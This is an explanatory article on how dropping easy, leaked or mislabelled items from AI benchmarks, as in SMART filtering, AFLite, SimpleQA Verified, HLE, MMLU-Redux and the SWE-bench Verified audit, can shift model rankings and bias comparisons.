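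The model in first place also tends to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this "winner's curse" using results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task coding test. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks and ranked the models again. Two models had tied for first at 79.2%. They kept first place in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed model took it in 26%. The researchers estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

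The correction assumes, for simplicity, that groups of models are exactly equal in ability. But it also performed well in a check that did not depend on this assumption. Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. This luck arises even without an optional filter, and choosing a filter after seeing the results gives a nearly tied model another chance to benefit from it.

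To find which arbitrary choices matter most, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, retrained systems on five tasks 200 times for each source of variation. The choice of data examples caused the most variation, generally more than twice as much as the random starting values that researchers usually varied. In simulations based on these measurements, comparing two methods on a single run each gave a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real ones. This matters for filters because they also change the examples, which has a larger effect than most of the other things a careful experimenter would think to vary.

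The AI judges that grade current language models' free-form answers are another large source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences among three AI judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding more items doesn't remove the error from the choice of judge or the 15% chance that an optional filter changes the leader.

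Choosing whole tasks can have an even larger effect than choosing items. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. On another benchmark, Long Range Arena, leaving out one task put a different model first in two of the four cases they reported. Tasks differ from one another more than random samples of items do, so these reversals are weak evidence about a filter that drops scattered items, but they suggest that a filter that removes most of a category could change the winner.

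*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks for testing agents. It measured rank agreement from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Random selection did fairly well on average but fell as low as −0.19 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. A method that picked tasks to fit existing results reached 0.99 on one benchmark but only 0.48 on SciCode, because its choices didn't carry over well to different agents.

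Leech and co-authors catalogued questionable practices in machine learning in 2024, and a 2025 review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describes strong incentives to "rig" tests in areas that lack best-practice benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, provides the clearest demonstration of a false winner. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. In simulations, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted multiple variants to the real site and found that this could give a systematic advantage in the rankings even when the underlying models were identical. Because the selection was among models rather than filters, the study supports the general mechanism but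 does not show how often anyone selects filters this way.

### Where the comparison with psychology breaks down

The 61% from psychology and the 57% from the benchmark calculation measure different things. A psychologist needs a p-value below 0.05 to claim a finding, so false positives are normally unusual, and flexible analysis raises their rate from 5% to 61%. When two equally able models take the same test, one will nearly always be ahead, with or without a filter, so the benchmark figure starts at 50%. The last column of the table above is the fairer comparison, and even ten optional filters raise the figure there only to 17%.

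Outsiders can also check benchmark results far more easily than psychology results. Simmons and colleagues argued that publishing data would not solve psychology's problem, because readers would have to download it and run their own analyses to see how much one decision mattered. They added that a researcher who leaves a group out of the report could also leave it out of the published data. With a public benchmark, everyone knows how many items there should be, and anyone with the models' item-level results can undo a filter in seconds or run every reasonable filter in a multiverse analysis. If the evaluator withholds those results, an outsider can often run the models again, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit new participants.

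This advantage depends on the items being public and the models being available. Even then, long agent tasks can be too expensive for most outsiders to rerun. Some evaluators keep their items private because developers tune models to public ones, and then only the evaluator can restore what a filter removed. Private benchmarks can still produce false winners. Xu and colleagues note that the winner's curse persists on them because it comes from the limited number of tasks, not from anyone having seen the tasks.

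Because benchmark items are fixed, it is less obvious what a "false" winner is. Kotawala observes that for a reader who cares only about benchmark accuracy, the gap between two models is a fixed quantity and needs no significance test. A lead on the full or the filtered set is real for that set, and is misleading only when someone presents it as more than a lead on that set.

Finally, psychologists usually recruit new participants for each study, while AI developers use the same benchmark items thousands of times. In principle this makes the problem worse, since developers can learn from earlier scores which approaches suit a particular test. Dehghani and colleagues describe a theoretical result that scores can stop indicating quality once the number of attempts far exceeds the number of items. They also review several studies that found much less of this overfitting in practice, including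 one of competitions on the website Kaggle. Those studies are only partly reassuring about filters, because they examined whether developers had fitted their models to a fixed set of items. An optional filter also lets an evaluator choose items that suit particular models.

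## What happens when easy items are dropped?

Dropping the items that all strong models solve saves money and mostly leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking becomes less reliable when easy items are identified using only one model, or when the remaining items are so hard that models score close to chance.

### The case for dropping easy items

A saturated test costs as much to run as a new one but gives less information. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* made the case for a harder test, HLE. By Wang's rule of thumb, if two similar models each answer 100 questions and score 90%, only about nine of the questions help to decide which is ahead. Differences near the top of the scale are also easy to overlook. A model that scores 97% makes one and a half times as many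 mistakes as one that scores 98%.

Some evaluators replace the whole test. Artificial Analysis replaced three saturated tests in its index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On one test in the revised index, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 11.6%, and several models solved nothing. A test that hard leaves plenty of room for progress, but it can't separate the models that fail every item.

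Filtering an old test takes less work than writing a new one because the questions and answer keys already exist. But filtering adds no evidence that one model is ahead of another, so it helps evaluators only if they use the effort saved to add more items that separate the models.

### SMART filtering

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two American universities, takes the most careful approach to dropping easy items. It covers three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, the science test ARC, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The researchers first removed exact duplicates and any group of questions that differed in form from the rest, such as the moral scenarios in MMLU. They then applied three filters independently, so their order made no difference.

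The first filter removes easy items. The researchers took seven high-ranking open models, each from a different organisation, and counted an item as easy if all seven answered it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. They kept a random 10% of these items and labelled them, so that later evaluators could check that newer models could still answer them.

The second filter detects leaked items. The researchers showed each model the answer choices without the question. If all seven models still picked the right answer with a confidence above 0.8, the item had probably been in their training data. The third filter detects near-duplicates. The researchers used a language model to convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped questions with very similar lists, and dropped a random half of each group.

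| Test | Items before | Items after | Rank agreement, before and after | Correlation with Chatbot Arena, before | Correlation with Chatbot Arena, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.951 | 0.783 | 0.845 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.978 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.965 | 0.666 | 0.660 |

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 meaning the same order. Here the rankings cover 29 models, which form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, the tau values imply that about ten pairs changed order on ARC, four or five on MMLU and seven on CommonsenseQA.

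The researchers also published scores for 11 of the models. On ARC, the small model Qwen-7B-Chat led Gemma-7B by 76.4% to 73.8% before filtering and trailed it by 51.8% to 53.1% afterwards. Neither was a filter model. Their scores imply that Qwen-7B-Chat solved about 88% of the removed items and Gemma-7B about 83%. Most of those items were easy for all seven larger models, but they still separated the two small ones, and dropping them removed Qwen-7B-Chat's advantage. Which items count as easy therefore depends on the models the evaluator uses to define "easy".

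On CommonsenseQA, Yi-34B led Gemma-2-27B by 0.3 points (about four questions) before filtering and trailed it by 0.1 points (about one question) afterwards. The removed easy items can't explain this small swap, because both were filter models and so had solved all of them. The likely cause is the third filter, which drops similar questions at random. On MMLU, all 11 models kept their order.

#### Agreement with human preferences

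The researchers used Chatbot Arena's scores, which come from people's votes, as an outside check. On ARC, filtering raised the correlation with these scores from 0.783 to 0.845, while a random subset of the same size reached only 0.774. On MMLU, the filtered test reached 0.776 and the random subset 0.767, almost no difference, and on CommonsenseQA the correlation fell slightly. The improvement is substantial on one of the three tests. It also comes from all three filters together, so dropping easy items may explain only part of it. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, given the private testing that *The Leaderboard Illusion* documented there.

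#### What the filter did to the tests

The researchers checked whether the method depended on having seven filter models. Random groups of four removed 72.9% of ARC instead of 68.9%, and 41.2% of CommonsenseQA instead of 34.3%. The researchers considered these results stable. But the check only compared how much the filters removed, and two filters can remove equal shares of a test and still favour different models.

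Scores fell after filtering. The best model, Qwen2-72B, dropped from 84.1% to 74.3% because the filtered test had fewer questions. It failed about 2,230 questions on the full test and about 2,060 on the filtered one. The researchers took the lower scores as a sign that MMLU might not be saturated, but filtering gives a model no more room to improve.

Filtering also changed what MMLU covers. It removed 73% of the questions on high school government and politics and 67% of those on high school psychology, but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. This shift benefits a model that is good at algebra, even if nobody intended it. An evaluator who wants a harder test with the original mix of subjects has to filter within each subject or weight the subjects afterwards.

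### Adversarial filtering with AFLite

SMART filtering drops an easy item only when seven models agree. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, relies on a single filter model. It removes items whose answers are easy to predict from the way that model represents them:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data for the task, then have it convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, and have each one predict the answers to items it has not seen.
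3. Remove the items that a large enough share of the classifiers predict correctly.
4. Repeat with the items that are left, until a round removes only a few.

The original algorithm filtered a whole dataset before it was split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues adapted it to train its classifiers only on training items and apply the filter to the test items. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test items.

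#### An experiment with 18 filter models

Phang and colleagues used 18 models that were current in 2021, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still unusually thorough because the researchers used each model as the filter and then evaluated every model on all of the filtered tests. They repeated the training and the filtering three times each and averaged the results.

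Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so a random guess is right about a third of the time. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Stronger filter models produced tests that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The effect on the two common-sense tests was smaller, and most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that the models had not yet saturated these tests, so the classifiers used for filtering could not identify the easy items as readily.

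The ranking of the models changed with which model filtered the items. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filter models distorted the ranking greatly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the filter. This held even when the researchers excluded cases where a model was tested on items filtered by its own base model.

In those cases, filtering also put models at a disadvantage when the filter used their own base model. All but the weakest fell several places, the weakest were already at the bottom, and none rose. The contestants were trained separately from the copies that did the filtering, so the handicap must come from what the shared base model had learned. The earlier example with models A, B and C showed this effect of a related filter model in numbers.

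#### Bias or noise?

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable order. As the filter gets stronger, more of the remaining items are too hard for any model, so models can only guess. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the scores lay between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky guesses could move a model several places. If so, the rankings differ between filters mostly because of random variation, and the differences are little help in judging whether the filters were biased.

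Noise fits the MNLI results well. The top four models scored between 90.2% and 90.8% on the full test, so small changes to the test could easily reorder them. On Cosmos QA, where the top four ranged from 83.2% to 87.6%, better models largely stayed ahead. But noise can't easily explain why a model is handicapped when the filter is its own base version, since chance would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up. The evidence for bias is therefore strongest where the filter is related to one of the models being compared, and much weaker for the general instability in rankings.

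Filtering also raised the share of disputed items. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the datasets' builders kept an item if at least three agreed. Agreement was lower among the items that survived AFLite, and it fell further as the filter models got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, the filtered test compares models on the items people disagreed about most. Using several filter models might reduce the handicap for any one of them, but it would not solve this problem, because all 18 showed the same tendency. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* similarly warns that wrong answer keys may make up a larger share of a test after filtering.

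#### Questions written to defeat a model

Builders can also use a filter model earlier, by asking people to write questions that it gets wrong. Phang and colleagues examined two datasets made this way. One of them, ANLI, contains questions about pairs of sentences, like MNLI, and was written in three rounds. In the second and third rounds, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, a model from 2019. Most models scored near chance on these rounds, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because only two of their models had served as targets, but the result is consistent with the filtering experiment.

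They advised testing a wide range of models on such datasets and never using the filter model's own score to measure how hard a dataset is.

### Why a filter model's first score is too low

A filter model's own score is misleading partly because of regression to the mean. Cases selected for being extreme tend to look less extreme the next time if luck helped make them extreme. Luck affects which items a language model gets right because its answers vary between attempts.

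Suppose a test has 1,000 items. A model always solves 600 of them, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. On its first run it gets about 700 right. The evaluator then drops those items and keeps the 300 or so that the model failed. These include the 200 it never solves and about 100 that it solves half the time but missed on this run.

If the evaluator reuses the answers from the first run, the model scores 0% on the filtered test. If the model tries again, it solves about half of the 100 unlucky items and scores nearly 17%. Someone who compares the two scores will see a large improvement, even though the model hasn't changed. A rival with the same abilities would score about 17% on its first attempt and would seem far better than the filter model.

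An evaluator can remove this error by filtering on one run and scoring on a fresh one, and the two equal models in the example then tie. A fresh run does not help with the other handicap, in which the filter removes items that suit one model's strengths. Phang and colleagues averaged over separately trained copies of each model, so bad luck in a single run can't explain why models fell when their own base was the filter.

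Stricter definitions of "easy" also limit the problem. SMART filtering counts a model's lucky guess towards removing an item only if the model was confident, and it removes the item only if six other models are also right.

### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA is a 2024 OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions that models answer from memory. Haas and colleagues cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Their three filter models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step.

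| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Drop questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their sites | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
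| Resolve conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of answers to numerical questions | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all the filter models solve | 1,000 | 55.6 |

When the researchers chose among questions from the same source, removed similar questions, and balanced topics, they preferred questions that all three filter models had failed. The cleaning had made the test easier, so at the end they dropped 73 questions that all three filter models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 2.8 points, roughly the drop expected if it had also solved nearly all of the 73.

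The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. Haas and colleagues published each model's score on the new test and how much that score differed from its score on the old test. Subtracting the difference from the new score gives the old one.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Change |
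|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9 | 39.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 (significant) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 (significant) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23.5 | 24.6 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 (significant) |
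| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 (significant) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 13.7 | 14.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.5 | 11.1 | −0.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first, but two of the 78 pairs of models changed order. OpenAI's o4-mini trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by 2.6 points on the old test and led it by 4.7 on the new one. DeepSeek R1 went from 0.4 points behind Claude Opus 4 to 5 points ahead.

#### Did the filter models cause the reversals?

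The score changes partly fit the idea that filtering puts the filter models and their relatives at a disadvantage. GPT-4o was a filter model and lost 3.5 points. The two Claude models, successors of the filter model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost at least 4 points each. DeepSeek R1 gained, and no DeepSeek model was used as a filter. However, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 come from the same company as GPT-4o and all gained, so sharing a developer with a filter model was not enough to lower a score.

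Haas and colleagues also rewrote the answer keys so that numerical questions accept a range. For example, the old key for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 was 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 is now marked right instead of wrong. This step removed no questions, yet it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 questions. Wider ranges can only help a model that gives an answer. On the new test, o4-mini attempted 96.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 33.9%, so the wider ranges may have contributed to that reversal too.

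The choice of metric matters even more. F1 is twice the accuracy divided by one plus the share of questions attempted, so a model scores higher if it declines questions it would have got wrong. On the new test, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 12.5% of all questions correctly and o4-mini 23.0%. If each model attempted about the same share of questions on the old test, accuracy there was about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for o4-mini, 22% for Claude Opus 4 and 31% for DeepSeek R1. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini was therefore probably ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on both versions, and DeepSeek R1 ahead of Claude Opus 4, so neither pair would have changed places.

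SimpleQA Verified shows that revising a test can change the order of models, but gives only weak evidence that dropping easy items caused the change. Publishing every model's score after each revision step, as Haas and colleagues did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would show which steps changed the order.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Early scores on HLE were low partly because a question was included only if leading models failed it. On the first public version, which had 3,000 questions, GPT-4o scored 3.3% and OpenAI's o1 scored 9.1%.

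Models scored above zero on HLE partly because of regression to the mean. The organisers attribute these scores to inconsistency, since a model that fails a question once may guess it correctly later. They kept such questions instead of filtering again, and warned that small changes in scores near zero are poor evidence of progress. The same caution applies to the first few points in any plot of HLE scores over time.

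#### From 2,700 questions to 2,500

HLE soon had 2,700 public questions, and the organisers settled on 2,500 in April 2025 after removing reported errors and searchable questions. According to Scale Labs, they flagged a question as searchable if a model failed it without search but got it right with search. The search models came from OpenAI and Perplexity. People then checked each flagged question and removed those that were easy to look up. The organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve.

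This easy-item filter targets questions that are easy only with a search tool, so it lowers the scores of models that can search. It could slightly raise the scores of models without search, because it removes questions that the filter models had failed. The revision's effect on a comparison can therefore depend on whether the evaluator allows tools.

Scale Labs reported that models performed similarly on the 2,700-question and 2,500-question versions, but the order of models with close scores could still have changed. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the older version, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, the top model scored 18.81% and the next 9.15%, a lead that no plausible revision would reverse. Further down, four models scored 5.22%, 5.19%, 5.07% and 5.04%, within five questions of one another on a test that later lost at least 200. Scale Labs warns on the same page against ranking models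 on gaps this small, and it gives models the same rank unless their confidence intervals are clearly apart.

#### Versions since 2025

Several versions of HLE are now in use. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions and repaired faulty ones for *HLE-Verified* because they were concerned that errors could distort comparisons between models. The Center for AI Safety, one of HLE's two founding organisations, continually updates another version, HLE-Rolling. In September 2026, it replaced some easy questions in HLE-Rolling with harder ones from a held-out set. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a version to move to when errors in the original questions prevent scores from rising further.

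Replacing easy questions has an advantage over dropping them, because the new questions can separate models that the old ones could not. But the release announcement on Scale Labs' page does not explain how the organisers decided which questions were easy, or which models they used. Without that information, readers can't judge whether the replacements put any current model at a disadvantage. The models used to screen the original questions are less of a concern because they are obsolete. They matter only if current models share their particular weaknesses.

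Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond, a smaller version of HLE, as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses this version in its overall index, so the choice of those questions affects the ranking, as does the choice of questions in CritPt.

Evaluators add their own filters. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports HLE results on 2,158 of the 2,500 questions, leaving out those with images so that it can compare text-only models. Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% is for that subset. Scale Labs uses all the public questions, but one entry on its leaderboard, at 24.37%, has a margin of error consistent with about 2,160 questions, not 2,500. That model was probably tested on only the text questions, but it appears in the same table as models tested on all of them.

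#### Has the order changed between versions?

None of these announcements reports that two models changed places between versions of HLE. This is weak evidence that the order held, because the announcements do not compare named models' scores on the old and new questions. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, the models in third and fourth place have 46.44% and 46.12%, a difference of eight questions in 2,500. If a revision replaced a few dozen questions, the fourth-place model could move into third by doing slightly better on the replacements.

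## What happens when ambiguous or mislabelled items are dropped?

Dropping faulty items usually makes scores a better measure of ability, but it can bias a comparison if reviewers check only the items that certain models fail. Audits have found faults in fewer than 1% of items on some tests and in more than half of those on one academic subject. They provide much less evidence on whether dropping the faulty items changes which model scores higher.

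### How a wrong key affects a comparison

A question in SVAMP, a test of elementary arithmetic, describes 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags, along with 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to show how a wrong key causes right answers to be marked wrong. A model loses a point for answering 14 but gains one if it misreads the question and answers 2.

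Suppose model A answers a mislabelled item correctly, while model B gives the wrong answer listed in the key. The benchmark then marks B correct and A wrong. Dropping the item shifts the difference in their number of correct answers by one in A's favour. Correcting the key shifts it by two, because B loses a correct answer and A gains one.

Wrong answer keys matter most when scores are high. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores about 95%. Among models close to that limit, the faulty items may account for most of the remaining differences in score.

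### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know whether the last few failures on old, saturated tests were real model errors. They took 15 such tests, covering skills from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and used random subsets of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and read every one that at least one model had failed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked information or allowed too many answers. One contradictory question, from the school maths test GSM8K, begins with ten stalls and ends with cows in "each of the twenty stalls". The researchers called the cleaned tests platinum benchmarks.

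Faulty items had caused more than half of the models' failures on eight of the 14 tests where results could be compared before and after those items were dropped. The share was 77% on SVAMP, 48% on GSM8K and 10% on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

Most faulty items did not lower most models' scores. On GSM8K, the researchers removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected the answer key for another, and the average number of failures per model fell only from 10.1 to 5.2. The average model had therefore matched the original key on about 22 of the 27 faulty questions. The intended meaning may have been clear despite the fault, or the models may have seen the answers in training.

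The study doesn't show whether the models' ranking changed, because it gives the original results only as averages across models. The ranking could easily have changed among the leaders. On the cleaned GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 failed one question, OpenAI's o1 failed two and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed three. These gaps are smaller than the roughly five points that the average model had lost to faulty questions.

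### Label errors in ten older test sets

An earlier study did compare rankings. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged items whose labels differed from a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. About half of the flagged items were errors, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

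Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Removing the mislabelled images or correcting their labels barely changed the ranking, partly because the images with corrected labels made up less than 3% of the test. On those images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, the best network on the original test, came 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

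The researchers next removed correctly labelled items at random to see what would happen if the corrected items made up more of the test. When their share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after a similar increase. These networks are now obsolete, but filtering out easy items today can likewise give the remaining items more weight.

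Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The method used to find the errors may also have contributed to the changes in ranking. On ImageNet, the algorithm used a ResNet-50 to flag items, and an item joined the corrected group only if most workers preferred the algorithm's suggested label to the original. The group therefore contains only items where a ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label and was right, which favours networks that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second on these items. On CIFAR-10, the flagging model was a VGG network, as were the two networks that changed places.

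### MMLU-Redux

Choosing items at random avoids this problem. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and 14 experts checked them. The random sample let the researchers estimate the error rate of the whole test at 6.5%. Virology had the most errors, with 57 of the 100 sampled questions at fault.

The researchers reported large changes in ranking in the five subjects they re-examined. Among the ten models compared on the cleaned virology test, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. The reported rise, from 16th to first, is larger because 16th was the model's place on HELM, a public leaderboard with more than 50 models. The cleaned test has only 43 questions, and the ten models scored between 86% and 93%, so three questions separated first place from last.

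Some of the reported changes can't come from dropping items. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% after the researchers excluded the 17 faulty questions in the sample. GPT-4 had missed so few questions that it should still have scored above 80%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94% in the same subject, which the exclusions can't explain either. A fault in recording or grading the answers is more likely. MMLU-Redux is therefore good evidence that MMLU contains many errors, but weak evidence that the errors change rankings.

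Papers that use MMLU-Redux can also include different items. Gema and colleagues left the faulty questions in the file and labelled each by type of fault, so users must decide which types to exclude. Gema and colleagues counted 5,362 questions without faults out of 5,700, while *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) used a version with 5,399 questions.

### Which items get checked

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so reviewers often start with the ones that models fail. This finds wrong answer keys efficiently, but it misses those that models happen to match.

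Suppose models A and B are equally good and tie on a 500-item test with 20 wrong keys. On eight of those 20 items, A gives the right answer and B matches the key. On another eight, B gives the right answer and A matches the key. On the other four, both give the right answer. A's developer now examines all of A's failures, finds 12 wrong keys and drops those items. Every one of them was right to drop, but the eight wrong keys that A matched remain, so A now leads by eight items, or 1.6 points. If the developer corrects the 12 keys instead, A leads by 16 items, or 3.2 points.

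Examining the failures of both models would have found all 20 errors and preserved the tie. Vendrow and colleagues similarly inspected every failure by all 24 models they evaluated. They note that their method still misses faulty questions on which every model's answer matches the key. Such questions don't affect comparisons among the 24, but they could penalise a later model that reads an ambiguous question differently.

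Northcutt and colleagues measured how many errors a check can miss when it covers only the photographs that the algorithm flags. Experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, one from each category, and found errors in 16%. Since 89% of the photographs were unflagged, the researchers raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%. The first check had therefore missed more than two thirds of the errors. Most of the missed errors were photographs with more than one correct label.

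### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers judged each task independently. OpenAI removed tasks with unclear bug reports or unfair tests and kept 500. The best open-source system scored 16% on the original and about twice that on the new version.

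Two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow and failed correct solutions that differed in some detail. For example, the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description from the algebra library SymPy covers a single bug, but the tests also check the fixes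 for two others. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate can't be extended to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The other 362 are probably sounder, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that accept bad solutions or require details that o3 happened to supply.

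Even the minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated for the whole set. Epoch AI was confident partly because three developers had approved each task. The later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard, or found faults that became noticeable only when strong models kept failing the same tasks.

Dropping the 82 faulty tasks would favour o3 and models that resemble it. It would remove tasks that o3 often failed, along with any points that rivals had earned on them. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently would stay in without review. If a test for one of those tasks requires a function name that o3 tends to choose, a rival's equally good solution under a different name will still fail.

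However, some of the rivals' points on faulty tasks are undeserved. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, the model had to use a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly require. Its written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the benchmark's record over the previous six months. Dropping them could make the comparison fairer by removing credit for memorization, even though it would lower GPT-5.2's score relative to o3's.

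OpenAI did not publish a ranking without the faulty tasks, so the audit doesn't show whether removing them would change the order. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had separately left 23 tasks out of its own tests because they would not run. The audit would have been more informative if reviewers had also checked a small random sample of the other 362 tasks. If they had checked 60 and found no faults, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the 362 were faulty.

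### Finding suspect keys with item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' abilities and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to find wrong keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their panel had 114 AI models from 2023 to 2026. In the version they used, the probability that a model matches an item's key is

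c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply success changes with ability. The floor c reflects guessing by weak models, and the ceiling d is the success rate that the strongest models approach. On a sound item, d should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel worked in four steps:

1. Set aside 137 items where the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 where all the generative models gave the same answer.
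2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which stronger models tended to do better.
3. Fit each of the 19,164 remaining items twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0.
4. Rank the items by how much better the second version fits.

If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. The second version fit better for 874 items. Among the 200 most suspect, 95% had wrong keys, not counting items where the choice of answer was subjective. Among all 874, 81% had a wrong key or a subjective answer, compared with 3% of the items that the method did not flag.

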